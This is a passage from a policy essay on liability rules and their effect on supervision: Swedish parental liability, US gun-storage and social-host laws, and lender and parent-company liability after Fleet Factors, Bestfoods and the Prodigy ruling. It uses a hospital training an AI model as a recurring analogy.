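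For a hospital that has trained a model, the closest equivalent of the police interview is the inquiry after an accident. The staff who trained the model know best what went into it, and their statements could also establish that the hospital modified it. If liability depends on whether the hospital modified the model, the hospital has a reason to let them say as little as possible. Swedish professionals' experience gives this concern some support, though they were giving their opinion of parents' motives, which they did not observe directly.

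### Victims and the state compensation fund

The reform was also meant to strengthen the position of victims, but for some it made compensation harder to get. The Swedish state compensates victims of violent and certain other crimes if they cannot get the money elsewhere. Under the rules in force in 2010, a victim with a judgment against a teenager who had no money usually first had to ask the Enforcement Authority to collect the debt, to show that the teenager could not pay. Once the parents were liable, the victim also had to try to collect from them.

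An inquiry in 2012 described the consequences, as the 2025 inquiry recounts. If the victim could not show that the parents were unable to pay, the Crime Victim Authority could deduct the parents' share from the state compensation. Suppose that a court awards 30,000 kronor to a man whom a 16-year-old has injured, and that the state would otherwise have paid the full amount. With the 2025 cap, a victim who does not pursue the parents could receive only

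30,000 − 11,760 = 18,240 kronor.

An additional defendant therefore helps a victim only if they can pay and are easy to reach. The same would apply to the patient in the hospital example if a compensation fund refused to pay until the patient had sued both the hospital and a developer abroad.

### The 2017 evaluation

In 2016, after complaints had accumulated, the government ordered Brå to evaluate the reform. Regeringen's *Uppdrag till Brottsförebyggande rådet att utvärdera reformen om ett skärpt skadeståndsansvar* (2016) required Brå to examine how many parents courts had ordered to pay, whether they could afford it and how it had affected their families. Brå also had to examine the effects on victims and on families' willingness to take part in criminal proceedings, and whether the reform could have influenced youth crime.

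Brå completed its report in 2017. The English version, *Parental liability to pay damages for children's criminal offences* (Beutgen, Bogestam and colleagues, 2018), concluded that the reform was unlikely to have had the preventive effect the government intended. It also found negative effects on victims, parents and the justice system. It recommended that Sweden either abolish the new liability or amend it to protect poor families better, strengthen parents' procedural rights and help victims benefit from it.

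Those rights have a gap when only the child appeals. Even if the higher court finds that the child owes nothing, the parents may still have to pay, because the court does not examine their liability unless they appeal too.

Beutgen and colleagues also wanted, with reason, better ways to follow up how the system worked. In a Lund University law thesis, *En defekt lagstiftning?*, Rogowska (2020) notes that Brå had been unable to answer several questions because the authorities lacked statistics. Rogowska therefore read many district court judgments from 2018 to find out how many parents had to pay, how much, and for which crimes. Without such figures, Brå's conclusion about prevention was an informed judgement rather than a measurement.

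Rogowska also objected to how the rule divides liability between parents. Two parents share one cap, so each normally pays at most 5,880 kronor per event at the 2025 level, while a parent with sole custody pays up to 11,760. She argued that each parent's liability should be individual, so that nobody is worse off for having sole custody or taking more responsibility for a child. This part of the Swedish rule comes closest to making people liable because they are involved, although there is no evidence that any parent gave up custody because of it.

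Crime figures alone cannot fill the gap. *Children under 15 who commit serious offences* (Karlsson and Westlund, 2025) reports that the number of suspected offences involving children under 15 doubled over the past decade. The whole increase came after the reform, but this does not establish that the reform caused it or that parents ignored the law, because the increase might have been larger or smaller without the reform. Changes in reporting and police work also affect the number of suspected offences.

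The rule took effect across the whole country at once, so no Swedish families remained under the old rule for comparison. Because parents' liability ends when the child turns 18, a researcher could still have made an imperfect comparison by checking whether crime among 17-year-olds fell relative to crime among 18-year-olds after 2010. The two ages differ in other ways, including how courts punish them, but most of those differences existed before the reform.

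### Norway and Denmark

Norway could have provided another comparison. It introduced a similar rule in 1969, also hoping that parents would pay more attention to what their children were doing. Norwegian parents are liable, even without fault, for harm that their children cause intentionally or carelessly, if the child lives or is staying with them. According to the Swedish government's account from 2010, this liability was capped at 500 Norwegian kroner at first, 1,000 from 1976 and 5,000 from 1995. Since Norway's rule did not change when Sweden's did, the trend in Norwegian youth crime around 2010 could have indicated what would have happened in Sweden without the reform.

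In 2010, the Swedish government knew of no detailed evaluation of Norway's strict liability rule, which had been in place for four decades. Denmark had adopted a similar rule on 1 July 2009, explicitly to prevent crime. It made parents with custody of a child living at home liable for up to 7,500 Danish kroner for each harmful act by the child. The Danish rule was too recent for Sweden to learn from. Denmark also changed its law too close to Sweden's reform to serve as an unchanged comparison.

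The two neighbours therefore show that such rules can survive politically for a long time, but not that they work. Parents there are liable only if the child lives or stays with them, which in theory gives them a reason to send a difficult child elsewhere, but the caps on liability are so low that few parents would do so to save money.

### A higher cap, and the case for it

The 2025 inquiry, led by the Supreme Court justice Johan Danelius, considered whether Sweden should make parents' liability stricter. It advised against a general tightening, mainly because it was uncertain whether this would help prevent crime. But the government had told it to draft a stricter rule whatever it concluded, so it proposed raising the cap to a third of the price base amount. In 2025 that would have been 19,600 kronor, 7,840 more than the existing cap. The inquiry also recommended making parents liable for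 purely financial losses, such as those of fraud victims, whether or not the cap rose.

The government included both changes in a bill in 2026. On 19 May 2026, the parliamentary committee responsible for civil law (Civilutskottet) recommended that Parliament pass the bill, to take effect on 1 September 2026. The committee's report, *Ersättningsregler med brottsoffret i fokus*, records that only the Left Party and the Greens opposed the increase. They cited the inquiry's own doubts and the risk to poor parents.

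The bill would also let victims with a judgment get state compensation from the Crime Victim Authority without first pursuing the offender or anyone else who is liable. They would still have to establish what their own insurance covers.

The committee majority defended the higher cap partly by arguing that it would prevent crime, but its other arguments do not depend on any change in parents' behaviour. Somebody has to bear the cost of a smashed window or a broken jaw. Parents have usually had the best chance of influencing the child, and they can usually pay more easily than the child can. The majority therefore considered it reasonable for parents to bear more of the cost. A study that found no effect on crime would not refute this argument. Similarly, if liability did not lead a hospital to monitor its model any better, there would still be a case for compensating its patients.

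Another argument for the reform is that it would leave children with less debt. In 2010 the Enforcement Authority, the children's ombudsman and the children's charity BRIS all supported the reform, pointing out that unpaid damages made up 80% of the debts the authority was collecting from children. Civilutskottet argues that a young person without such debts has a better chance of avoiding a life of crime. This is plausible, but the child benefits only if the parents can afford to pay the damages and don't use their legal right to reclaim the full amount from the child.

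Defenders can also argue that the critical evidence is limited. Police officers and judges meet families in which a child is already under suspicion. If the reform worked, its successes would be in homes that never came to the authorities' attention, and a survey of professionals would miss them. For example, a father who had heard about the law might have asked where his son got a new telephone and made him return it. But no other study has found such successes either, and parents could respond in this way only if they knew about the rule and cared about a fairly small sum.

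A weak effect may also be due to the low cap, which is an argument for raising the cap. The increase from a fifth to a third makes the maximum two-thirds higher. In the earlier example, the couple would save 196 kronor a year by supervising their daughter more closely, instead of 118. For a parent like the mother in the Instagram case, 15 events at the 2025 level could cost 294,000 kronor instead of 176,400. The higher cap would therefore give most parents little extra incentive to supervise their children, but would greatly increase the debts of a few unless courts became more willing to reduce the damages. The government expects that courts may have reason to do so more often, but it left the rules on reductions unchanged.

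The Social Democrats supported the bill but wanted Parliament to ask the government for an evaluation, especially of the parents' liability and its effects on poor families. The committee turned this down because it assumed the government would follow up on the law if necessary.

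## Parental liability in the United States: gun storage, alcohol and general responsibility laws

Sweden's reform left no comparison group, but American states pass laws at different times, so researchers can compare states that have a law with states that do not. They have done this for two narrow duties, keeping guns away from children and not hosting parties where teenagers drink, but have hardly studied the broad laws that make parents responsible for whatever their child does.

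Parents can tell more easily whether they have met a narrow duty than a general one. A mother who locks her pistol in a safe has complied with a storage law. Under a general duty to control her son, she can never be certain that she has done enough, and under strict liability she would be liable for the harm he causes even if she had.

### What gun storage laws require

Child-access prevention laws hold gun owners responsible for leaving a gun where a child can get it. At the start of 2025, 35 states and the District of Columbia had some version of these laws (MacAllister, Miller and Swanson, 2025, *The effect of child access prevention laws on adolescent suicide*).

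Most states with child access prevention laws punish careless storage, so prosecutors only have to show that the owner should have realised a child might get the gun. Nine states punish only reckless supply, according to a 2024 count by the research organisation RAND, cited in *Do child access prevention laws prevent gun violence?* from The Journalist's Resource. Prosecutors there must prove that the adult was aware of the risk. Georgia, for example, forbids adults to intentionally, knowingly or recklessly supply a minor with a pistol or revolver, but does not specify whether or how they must lock a handgun away.

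Since February 2024, Michigan has required adults to lock up their guns if they know, or reasonably should know, that someone under 18 is likely to be on the premises. They can keep the gun in a locked box, or unload it and fit a device that stops it from working. Prosecutors can bring charges if a child gets hold of an unsecured gun and carries it in public, handles it dangerously in front of someone, or shoots a person with it.

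*Holding Gun Owners Accountable* (2026), a study by the gun-control advocacy group Everytown Research & Policy, counted 34 accidental shootings by children in Michigan between when the law took effect and the end of 2025. Prosecutors charged the gun's owner in at least 23 of them. By the end of January 2026, courts had convicted 22 of the 28 adults charged, and most of the known sentences were probation.

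### Deaths and injuries under the storage laws

Most studies of these laws compare trends. Suppose that gun killings by teenagers fall from 100 to 80 a year in states that adopt a storage law, and from 100 to 96 in states that do not. The estimated effect of the law is then

80 / 96 ≈ 0.83,

a reduction of about 17%, provided that both groups of states would otherwise have followed the same trend.

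Those numbers are invented, but Anderson, Sabia and Tekin (2021), in *Child access prevention laws and juvenile firearm-related homicides*, also found a 17% reduction, in gun homicides committed by people under 18. They used FBI records from 1985 to 2013. The reduction came mainly from states with the strictest standard, which punishes careless storage. They found no link between the laws and gun homicides by adults, or homicides that juveniles committed without a gun. If something else, such as better policing, had been reducing violence in the states that adopted storage laws, these other killings would probably have fallen too.

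*Child Access Prevention Firearm Laws and Firearm Fatalities* (Azad and colleagues, 2020) covers the 13,697 gun deaths of children up to 14 between 1991 and 2016. Storage laws were associated with 13% fewer deaths, with similar reductions for homicides, suicides and accidents. Here too, the reductions were largest where the law punished careless storage.

The evidence on suicide is weaker than it first appears. Kivisto and colleagues (2021) estimated that storage laws reduced gun suicides among 14- to 18-year-olds by 13%. But their figures also showed 9% fewer suicides by other means in the same age group, which a locked gun cabinet can hardly explain. MacAllister and colleagues treated this second figure as a measure of whatever else was different about the states with storage laws, and divided it out:

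0.87 / 0.913 ≈ 0.95.

That leaves a reduction of about 5%, with a margin of error from a 15% reduction to a 7% increase. When they corrected with adult gun suicides instead, the reduction was 8%, again not clearly different from zero. The same problem may affect other estimates. MacAllister and colleagues point out that a RAND team credited storage laws in every state with potentially preventing 1,075 gun suicides and 805 suicides by other means over six years.

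The correction could be too large. If owners lock up their guns because of their children, another adult in the house may also be safer, so part of the fall in adult suicides would be an effect of the law. This objection does not apply to suicides by other means, so the 5% figure is harder to dismiss than the 8% one.

In *Preventable tragedies*, Cannon, Reese and colleagues (2023) compared four kinds of law. They worked for Everytown and used its database of news reports, which contained 2,448 accidental shootings by children between 2015 and 2021.

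| When the gun owner is liable | Accidental shootings by children, compared with states that have no storage law |
|---|---|
| The gun is not locked up while out of the owner's possession | 72% lower |
| A child is likely to get an unsecured gun | 41% lower |
| A child does get an unsecured gun | 24% lower |
| The owner intentionally or recklessly gives a child access | No clear difference |

The study adjusted for gun ownership, income, education and several other differences between states. But it mostly compared states with one another, and few strengthened their laws during the period. States that pass the strictest laws may well have already had more cautious gun owners. Cannon and colleagues accept that their data cannot establish cause.

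Michigan's record is too short to add much evidence. Accidental shootings by children there fell from 25 in 2024 to 10 in 2025, the law's first full year, and Everytown calls the drop encouraging. However, the 2024 figure was a record high, and the law was in force for all but the first six weeks of that year. The two years average 17.5 shootings, slightly above the state's annual average of 16 since 2015.

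In *Evidence About Effects of Gun Policies Grows* (2023), RAND rated the evidence that storage laws reduce gun homicides and self-inflicted gun injuries among young people as "supportive". The fifth and last scheduled edition of RAND's review, released in January (RAND, 2026), draws on 207 studies of gun laws of all kinds. *What 30 years of US gun policy research actually reveals* (Napoletano, 2026) reports that the rating is still "supportive", the highest available, for suicides, accidents and homicides among the young, and that the evidence is strongest for laws against careless storage. The rating reflects confidence that the laws have an effect, but estimates of its size vary. In the studies behind the 2024 edition, estimated reductions ranged from 10% to 76%.

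### Whether owners lock their guns

Miller, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Child Access Prevention Laws and Firearm Storage*, surveyed a national sample of 2,950 gun owners in 2019. After adjusting for other differences, they found that owners in states with laws against careless storage were no more likely to lock their guns than owners elsewhere. Most owners did not know whether their state had such a law. Miller and colleagues concluded that earlier studies had overstated the number of lives these laws saved.

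The results of a newer survey partly differ. Oliphant, Degli Esposti and colleagues (2026), in *Child access prevention laws and firearm storage in the US*, analysed answers from 2,264 gun owners in 2023, nearly a third of whom kept at least one gun loaded and unlocked. Storage laws as a whole made no clear difference after adjustment, but owners in states with the most stringent laws were less likely to keep a gun this way. When they split the sample by county, they found a link between storage laws and safer storage only in the least socially vulnerable counties. Both surveys cover a single point in time, so neither can show whether owners changed their habits when a law took effect.

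Storage laws could also save lives by discouraging gun purchases. Rosanna Smart, who leads RAND's review, told the radio station KUNC in 2020 that the laws might put some people off buying a gun. RAND had not investigated whether this or safer storage explained the laws' effect. In Shavell's terms, locking a gun is care and owning one is activity. Ownership could matter a good deal, because RAND finds that household gun ownership is associated with 60% of the variation in suicide rates between states. Fewer purchases would also help to explain why gun suicides fell among adults.

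This kind of withdrawal might be a welcome effect of gun laws. If liability led a hospital to stop both training and using its model, the hospital's safety statistics would also improve, but patients would lose any benefit the model had provided. A fall in recorded harm therefore cannot by itself show that a liability rule has improved supervision.

### Adults who host drinking teenagers

Social host liability makes the private host of a party liable for harm done by guests who drink there. *Social Host Liability* (2021), part of a US government report on underage drinking, describes the usual case, in which a host supplies alcohol to someone underage who then injures another person.

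Some parents host parties where teenagers drink because they would rather have an adult supervising. If these parents are liable for what happens next, they may watch their guests more carefully, or they may stop hosting, in which case the teenagers might drink in a car park and drive home. A hospital faces a similar choice over further training of an AI model. The parent becomes liable by getting involved, and may have done so to make things safer.

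*Social host liability for minors and underage drunk-driving accidents* (Dills, 2010) used differences in state law to test which effect was stronger. Liability for hosts reduced the drunk-driving death rate among 18- to 20-year-olds by 9%. Dills found no effect on deaths in crashes where the driver was sober, so safer roads or cars are less likely to explain the result. Surveys suggested that teenagers drank about as much as before but drove drunk less often.

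If that is right, the feared harm from withdrawal was smaller than the benefit. It is unclear from the death rate how the benefit came about. Hosts may have begun to supervise better, by taking away car keys or arranging lifts, or there may have been fewer parties, with the drinking moving to places that nobody had to drive home from.

A later analysis of twenty drinking laws found a much smaller effect. According to 21 Debunked, a blog that opposes the American drinking age of 21, civil liability for social hosts was associated with a fall of only 1.7% in the ratio of alcohol-related fatal crashes. Dills used a death rate instead, so the two figures are not strictly comparable, but they suggest very different benefits. The same analysis found that laws against supplying alcohol to minors were associated with a 7.2% increase. Such bans may push teenagers to drink in more dangerous places.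 It is just as possible that states with the bans differ in ways the analysis did not account for, in which case its estimate for social hosts is also in doubt.

Social host laws can influence hosts only if hosts know about them. According to The Athena Forum, a 2014 study of these laws and underage drinking warned that authorities may not enforce or publicise them well. The study called for research that measures drinking before and after a law takes effect.

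### Laws that make parents answer for almost anything

At common law, American parents are liable for harm done by their child only if their own carelessness led to it. The victim has to connect something the parents did or failed to do with what the child did, which is difficult. State legislatures have therefore added statutes of their own, which Brank and Scott (2012), in *The Historical, Jurisprudential, and Empirical Wisdom of Parental Responsibility Laws*, divide into three groups:

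- Civil liability statutes let the victim of a child's offence sue the parents. They are basically strict, but Brank and Scott put the usual limits at between a few hundred and about two thousand dollars.
- Laws against contributing to a minor's delinquency make it a crime for any adult to encourage or help a child to offend.
- Parental involvement laws let a court make parents attend hearings, take parenting classes, or pay fines or the cost of the child's detention, often without any proof of fault.

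The civil statutes resemble Sweden's capped liability, and courts have mostly upheld them because they compensate innocent victims. Other statutes let courts order parents to pay restitution as part of the criminal process, and these sums can be large. In Michigan, a court ordered the parents of a boy who had vandalised his high school and set fires there to pay more than $700,000. The parents objected that nobody had shown they were at fault, but the appeal court upheld the order, partly because the law applied only to parents who had been responsible for supervising the child at the time. That condition makes the case one of the clearer American examples of liability triggered by involvement.

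Courts have been less willing to accept that a child's offence proves bad parenting. An ordinance in Davenport, Iowa, presumed that parents had failed to exercise reasonable control if their child got into trouble with the law twice. One affected parent was a divorced mother of three whose six-foot-two son was stronger than she was and kept offending despite her efforts. In 2010 the Iowa Supreme Court struck down the presumption as irrational because delinquency has many causes. Brank and Scott compare such rules to a university that cuts professors' pay when their students fail, although professors are not to blame for every failure just because teaching affects learning.

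Nobody has properly measured whether these laws reduce offending. Brank and Scott found "no systematic empirical examination of their effectiveness". More than a decade later, the psychologist Colleen Sbeglia and her colleagues reviewed the research for the *Annual Review of Criminology* and found little of it. Sbeglia told Knowable Magazine that parents might respond to the laws by watching their children more closely, "but we do not know".

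She blames the gap partly on county records, which make it hard to tell how often anyone uses the laws. Definitions also vary and change. San Francisco once defined truancy only as excessive absence, and later as missing more than 10% of school days. So researchers cannot easily make the comparisons they could make for gun deaths, which officials count in much the same way everywhere.

Sbeglia also describes how a penalty might make supervision worse. A single mother fined several hundred dollars may take extra shifts, which leaves her less time to supervise her son, and the two may quarrel about the money. A 2017 study followed 317 mothers and their recently arrested sons for two and a half years, and found less reoffending where mother and son had a good relationship. That makes Sbeglia's concern plausible, but the study did not test the effect of fines.

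### The parents of school shooters

In November 2021, fifteen-year-old Ethan Crumbley killed four people and injured seven at his high school in Oxford, Michigan, with a pistol that his father had bought for him days earlier. Michigan had no gun storage law at the time. Prosecutors charged both parents with involuntary manslaughter, arguing that they had failed to secure the gun or get their son mental health care. Juries convicted them in separate trials in early 2024, and each got at least ten years in prison. They were the first parents in the United States to be convicted over a mass shooting by their child.

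The convictions rested on the parents' failure to act on warning signs. Sbeglia notes that prosecutors had text messages, records of ignored calls and other evidence of neglect, and that without such evidence it is usually very difficult to separate a parent's responsibility from a teenager's. In September 2024, Georgia charged the father of a 14-year-old accused of killing four people at Apalachee High School, alleging that he had let his son have the weapon. The weapon was a rifle, so Georgia's law on supplying handguns did not apply.

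These cases show how far the general law can reach when parents ignore a known danger, but not that the threat of prison makes other parents more careful. School shootings are so rare that even the effect of storage laws on them is unclear. An earlier study by Anderson and Sabia, which The Journalist's Resource summarises, linked storage laws to an 18.5% fall in the share of high school students who carried guns, but could not detect any effect on school shootings.

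### Why a specific duty might work better

No study has compared a specific duty with a general one for the same kind of harm, so the best available approach is to look for features that the more successful laws share. Criminal penalties are an obvious candidate. The threat of prosecution may strengthen a duty, but it does not seem to be enough by itself and may not be necessary. Cannon and colleagues found no fewer accidental shootings under laws against reckless supply, which are also criminal. Drunk-driving deaths fell under social host liability of the kind Dills studied, which is often civil.

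Fault does not explain the pattern well either. Recklessness is a more serious form of fault than carelessness. American parents were also liable for their own carelessness long before these statutes existed. In Cannon's comparison, shootings were rarest where liability depended least on the owner's state of mind and the law required a lock whenever the gun was out of the owner's possession. Unlike strictly liable parents in France or Sweden, these owners can be sure of avoiding liability by using the lock.

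That favours the third explanation, that the duty is easy to obey. A lock is cheap and takes seconds to use, and there is little dispute afterwards about whether the owner used it. But owners in Miller's survey did not lock their guns more often, and most did not know the law. The explanation fits the strictest laws best. Oliphant and colleagues did find safer storage under those laws, though differences between the states could explain some or all of that.

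A comparable duty for the hospital would be to run a program that checks every discharge note against the patient's list of prescriptions before anyone sends it. The hospital could meet that duty, and prove it with a log, whether or not it had trained the model further. But lawmakers can write such a duty only for a danger they already know about. Just as a gun lock does not stop a son from driving too fast, a check for missing medicines would not detect that further training had made the model worse at recording allergies.

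## Lenders, parent companies and websites that became liable by getting involved

Banks, parent companies and websites can choose how closely to involve themselves with whoever does the harm. A bank can refuse a loan, a parent company can leave a factory's waste to the factory's managers, and a website can stop checking what its users post. This choice makes them more like a hospital deciding whether to train a model than a child's parents are. During the 1990s, American courts held these organisations liable partly because they were involved or could have had influence. Congress or the Supreme Court then cut back that liability, and economists have measured what happened to pollution afterwards.

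### The Fleet Factors ruling

CERCLA, the 1980 US hazardous-waste law known as Superfund, makes the owners and operators of a polluted site strictly and jointly liable for the clean-up, with no upper limit. An average clean-up cost $25 million to $30 million in 1995, according to figures cited in *Fresh Start or Fresh Water* (Bellon, 2021). The law exempted lenders that held rights over a site only as security for a loan and did not participate in managing it, but it did not define participation.

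In *United States v. Fleet Factors Corp* (1990), the Eleventh Circuit, the federal appeals court for Alabama, Florida and Georgia, defined the involvement that makes a lender liable much more broadly than lenders had expected. The finance company Fleet Factors had lent money to a cloth printer in Georgia since 1976, secured by the plant and its equipment. The printer stopped production in February 1981. According to the government, Fleet then set the prices of leftover stock, decided when to lay off staff, controlled who could enter the plant, and prevented the printer from selling several barrels of chemicals. In January 1984, the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) found 700 drums of toxic chemicals and 44 truckloads of material containing asbestos at the plant. The EPA spent nearly $400,000 dealing with them, and the government sued Fleet for the money.

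The government wanted a lender to lose its exemption if it took any part in management. The trial court, like several before it, thought that only involvement in the day-to-day running of the business should count. The Eleventh Circuit chose a test between the two, under which a lender was liable if it was so involved in the borrower's financial management that it could have influenced the treatment of waste, even if it never tried to. Fleet's ordinary lending before the plant closed did not meet this test, but its later conduct would if the government could prove it.

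The judges expected critics to say that lenders would now avoid polluting industries, or avoid any involvement with their borrowers' waste, and called these concerns "unfounded". They expected lenders to inspect a plant before lending, charge more if its waste treatment was poor, and insist on improvements. They also wrote that lenders could still monitor any aspect of a borrower's business. But a lender could not easily tell when monitoring would start to look like a capacity to influence.

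An exchange at the hearing shows why that worried lenders. A judge asked what would happen if Fleet repaired a hole in the roof and dislodged some asbestos. Fleet's lawyer answered that taking over the repair would open "a potential pandora's box" of liability for anything else under the roof, known or unknown. A hospital could similarly fear that correcting one fault in a model would make it liable for all the others.

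### Whether banks stopped lending

In a preliminary survey by the American Bankers Association, 63% of 7,041 lenders said they had rejected loan applications for fear of liability for hazardous waste, Healy reports in *Broader Shield Is Sought Against Cleanup Liability*. More than 275 said they had abandoned property that secured a loan rather than take it over. Some banks avoided whole industries with a history of pollution, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Bankers Hail Plan to Limit Lenders’ Liability on Toxics*.

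These figures come from an industry that was lobbying for an exemption, and the 63% includes any bank that had turned down even one application. Multinational Monitor (1991), a magazine critical of the banks, pointed out that the president of New York's bankers' association told Congress the problem was nationwide but gave only one example of a refused loan.

Borrowers reported a smaller effect. The U.S. Small Business Administration's *The Impact of Environmental Liability on Access to Capital for Small Business* (1996) summarises a survey of 1,322 small firms. Just over a tenth of those that had applied for a loan said that environmental liability had made it harder to get one. About a fifth of the firms that reported such a problem said that lenders had rejected them for environmental reasons, and all the lenders they approached had refused nearly 65% of this smaller group. Multiplying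 the three figures gives a rough estimate of how many applicants could not borrow at all:

0.10 × 0.20 × 0.65 ≈ 1.3%.

Firms with greater environmental risks were more likely to be refused at least once, but the survey found no significant effect on whether they eventually got the full amount they wanted. This fits the bankers' figures, because a firm that one bank rejects can often borrow from another. The exception was manufacturers, who found it harder to get the full amount and to complete their projects.

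Two other findings are less reassuring. Among firms that had not applied for a loan, the riskier ones were more likely to say that liability had influenced their decision, so counting only rejected applications understates the effect of liability. Firms that wanted to borrow for environmental improvements, such as pollution-control equipment, found it harder than others to overcome the risk. Liability had therefore made it harder to finance some of the precautions it was meant to encourage.

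Banks also seem to have done some of the supervision that the Eleventh Circuit had predicted. More than 22% of the firms reporting a problem mentioned the cost of environmental inspections that banks required.

### The 1996 safe harbour

The EPA tried to reassure lenders in 1992 with a rule that limited their liability, but another appeals court struck it down because the agency had no authority to decide who was liable. Congress then changed the law in September 1996. Under the current text, in the U.S. Code's *§ 9601. Definitions*, a lender must actually take part in managing a plant to count as participating in its management, and the capacity to influence the plant is no longer enough.

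A lender may inspect the site, write environmental conditions into the loan, enforce them, and require the borrower to clean up a spill. It loses its protection from liability if it takes over decisions about environmental compliance and so becomes responsible for handling hazardous waste, or otherwise runs the plant as a manager would. A lender that forecloses may keep the business going or wind it up, provided it tries to sell the property at the earliest reasonable time (EPA, *CERCLA Lender Liability Exemption*, 2007).

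This safe harbour permits monitoring but does not require it. A lender that never visits the site has the same protection as one that inspects it every month. The law therefore removed a possible reason not to monitor, but also much of the financial reason to do it.

### Pollution after lenders became safer

Economic theory allows for either result. Bellon describes a 1995 model by the economist Rohan Pitchford in which less liability for lenders leads to less pollution. Suppose that a factory earns 100 in a normal year and goes bankrupt if it has an accident. If it owes its lender 40, it keeps 60 in a normal year. A filter that lowers the risk of an accident by five percentage points is then worth

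0.05 × 60 = 3

to the factory. If the lender is liable for accidents and therefore demands 55, the factory keeps only 45 and the filter is worth 2.25. Making the lender liable has weakened the factory's own reason to be careful. Other models predict the opposite, because a liable lender can monitor the factory or offer it better terms for being safe.

Bellon used the 1996 law to test these predictions. Before the law, lenders in the Eleventh Circuit's three states could be held liable under the Fleet Factors test, while several courts elsewhere held lenders liable only if they had actually participated in management. The law therefore reduced liability most in those three states. Bellon compared the change in pollution there with the change in the rest of the country, using 1992–1999 records on about 3,400 industrial sites, 250 of them in the three states.

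On-site pollution of the kind Superfund covers rose about 13% relative to the other states. The share of sites with at least one waste-rule violation rose 2.5 percentage points, from an average of about 12%. Plants also became less likely to change their production processes to prevent pollution. Their output did not change measurably, so the extra pollution did not come from making more goods. Air pollution, for which Superfund does not make owners liable, did not rise.

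Bellon concludes that banks had been pressing borrowers to pollute less and stopped when the banks' money was no longer at risk. The increase was greater at heavily indebted firms, at firms close to bankruptcy, and for chemicals that cause cancer, which fits this explanation. But Bellon did not observe banks' inspections or conversations with borrowers. All the sites that lost the stricter rule were in one region, so some other change in those states after 1996 could have contributed. Bellon checked twelve measures of the states' taxes, economies and public finances and found no such change.

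A later version, *Fresh Start or Fresh Water* (2026), estimates that investment in pollution control fell by 14.7%, compared with 37% for the nearest measure in the earlier version. It also reports that lenders facing more liability charged less favourable prices, as the Eleventh Circuit had expected. These lenders may also have monitored borrowers by making shorter loans, since a borrower has to satisfy the bank each time it renews.

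Charging polluters more for loans may not be enough to reduce pollution. In *Priced Only When It Hurts*, Ongena, Qui and colleagues (2026) studied American banks that became subject to stress tests, in which regulators check whether a bank could survive a crisis. These banks began to charge polluting borrowers noticeably more, but the borrowers' emissions did not fall. Fleet Factors gave banks a reason to care about the waste itself, whereas the stress tests mainly made risky loans more expensive to hold.

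If fear of liability had severely restricted credit before 1996, removing it should have let firms in the three states expand. Bellon found 2% more employment but no clear change in production. But the study covers mostly large plants, with an average of 591 workers, so it cannot rule out that small firms had lost access to credit.

### Parent companies after Bestfoods

Companies often put a risky business into a subsidiary, a separate company that they own. If the subsidiary goes bankrupt, its parent normally loses what it invested but does not have to pay the remaining debts. Superfund created an exception for parents that operated a polluted site themselves, and appeals courts disagreed about what operating meant. Some held a parent liable if it could control its subsidiary, others only if it actually did so. The rest applied ordinary company law, under which a court can hold the parent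 liable for abusing the separation between the two companies, for instance by using it to commit fraud.

The Supreme Court settled the matter in *United States v. Bestfoods* (1998). The case concerned a chemical plant owned by Ott, a subsidiary of the food company CPC, later renamed Bestfoods. The justices kept the rule about abuse but otherwise made a parent liable only if it operated the plant itself. An operator must "manage, direct, or conduct operations specifically related to pollution", according to the ruling as quoted in Waste360's *Are Parents Liable for Subsidiary Sin?* A parent may appoint the subsidiary's directors, approve its budget and follow its performance without becoming liable.

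The line between supervising a plant and operating it is still difficult to apply to people who deal with pollution. *US v. Bestfoods Postscript* (Cannon and Michaels, 2003) describes how CPC's environmental affairs director asked Ott to keep him informed about pollution problems and also gave it advice. When the case went back to the lower court, CPC's opponents claimed that this went beyond a parent company's normal supervision. Asking for reports is normal, but somebody who then tells the plant what to do comes closer to operating it.

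Akey and Appel (2020), in *The Limits of Limited Liability*, used the ruling much as Bellon used the 1996 law. Bestfoods reduced parents' liability in the half of the country where courts had used one of the two control tests, and changed little elsewhere. Akey and Appel followed emissions from 1994 to 2003 at the plants of 6,953 parent companies. They mainly compared plants with the same parent in the same year, so a change in the parent's general policy cannot explain the results.

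In the five years after the ruling, plants in the affected areas increased their ground pollution by 5–9% relative to plants elsewhere. They also made 15–17% fewer improvements to production processes to prevent pollution. Their output and employment did not change measurably. The effect was strongest at subsidiaries that were already short of money, whose clean-up costs a parent might have had to cover. Plants without a parent company did not pollute more, which makes a regional cause unlikely.

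Shares in parent companies with many affected plants rose about 1% more than others around the Supreme Court hearing, though not around the decision. Investors may have guessed the outcome from the judges' questions and expected the ruling to save these companies money. Akey and Appel also found that more subsidiaries had poor credit scores after the ruling, perhaps because parents saw less reason to keep them solvent.

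Reducing parent companies' liability thus increased pollution, which suggests that the earlier liability had made them take more care. The details fit poorly with the idea that liability triggered by involvement had led many parents to step back. In places that used the actual-control test, a parent could have avoided liability by letting its subsidiary run itself. If many had done so, and their plants had become dirtier as a result, they should have become more involved again after Bestfoods, offsetting some of the increase in pollution. Yet pollution rose by similar amounts under both control tests. This evidence is indirect, because Akey and Appel did not observe how closely parents supervised their subsidiaries.

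Under Bestfoods, parent companies are still liable if they direct the part of a subsidiary's business that concerns pollution. They can avoid this liability by limiting their supervision to the rest of the business. Pollution may have increased partly because parents kept their own environmental experts away from the plants, but the study cannot separate this from the simpler explanation that parents had less money at stake.

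### Prodigy, Section 230 and the EU rule

Websites provide the clearest example of liability for involvement. The online service CompuServe carried a newsletter that it did not check before publication. When a competitor of the newsletter sued over statements in it, a federal court in New York ruled in *Cubby v. CompuServe* (1991) that the service, like a bookshop, would be liable only if it knew or had reason to know that the statements were defamatory.

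CompuServe's rival Prodigy advertised itself as a service for families. It had rules for what users could post, software that screened for offensive words, and volunteers who could delete messages. In October 1994, an anonymous user accused the brokerage firm Stratton Oakmont of fraud on Prodigy's financial discussion board. In *Stratton Oakmont v. Prodigy* (1995), a New York trial judge held that Prodigy was a publisher because it had chosen to control what appeared on its boards. Prodigy could therefore be liable for the accusation, as a newspaper would be for a reader's letter, even though it had not known about the post. If Prodigy had not moderated its boards, it could have used CompuServe's defence.

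The judge in the Prodigy case dismissed the fear that services would give up moderation, reasoning that the market would pay them for the extra control and the resulting risk. The Eleventh Circuit had made a similar prediction about loans, which was more plausible because a lender can inspect each plant and price the loan accordingly. Prodigy had around two million subscribers and could not charge each of them according to the risk of being sued over their messages.

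Congress reversed the ruling in February 1996 with Section 230 of the Communications Act. The law does not treat an online service as the publisher of what its users write, or hold it liable for removing, in good faith, material it considers objectionable. The protection applies whether or not the service moderates. In *Zeran v. America Online* (1997), a federal appeals court extended it to services that fail to act on a complaint. The judges argued that liability after a complaint would lead services to delete lawful messages and discourage them from looking for harmful ones.

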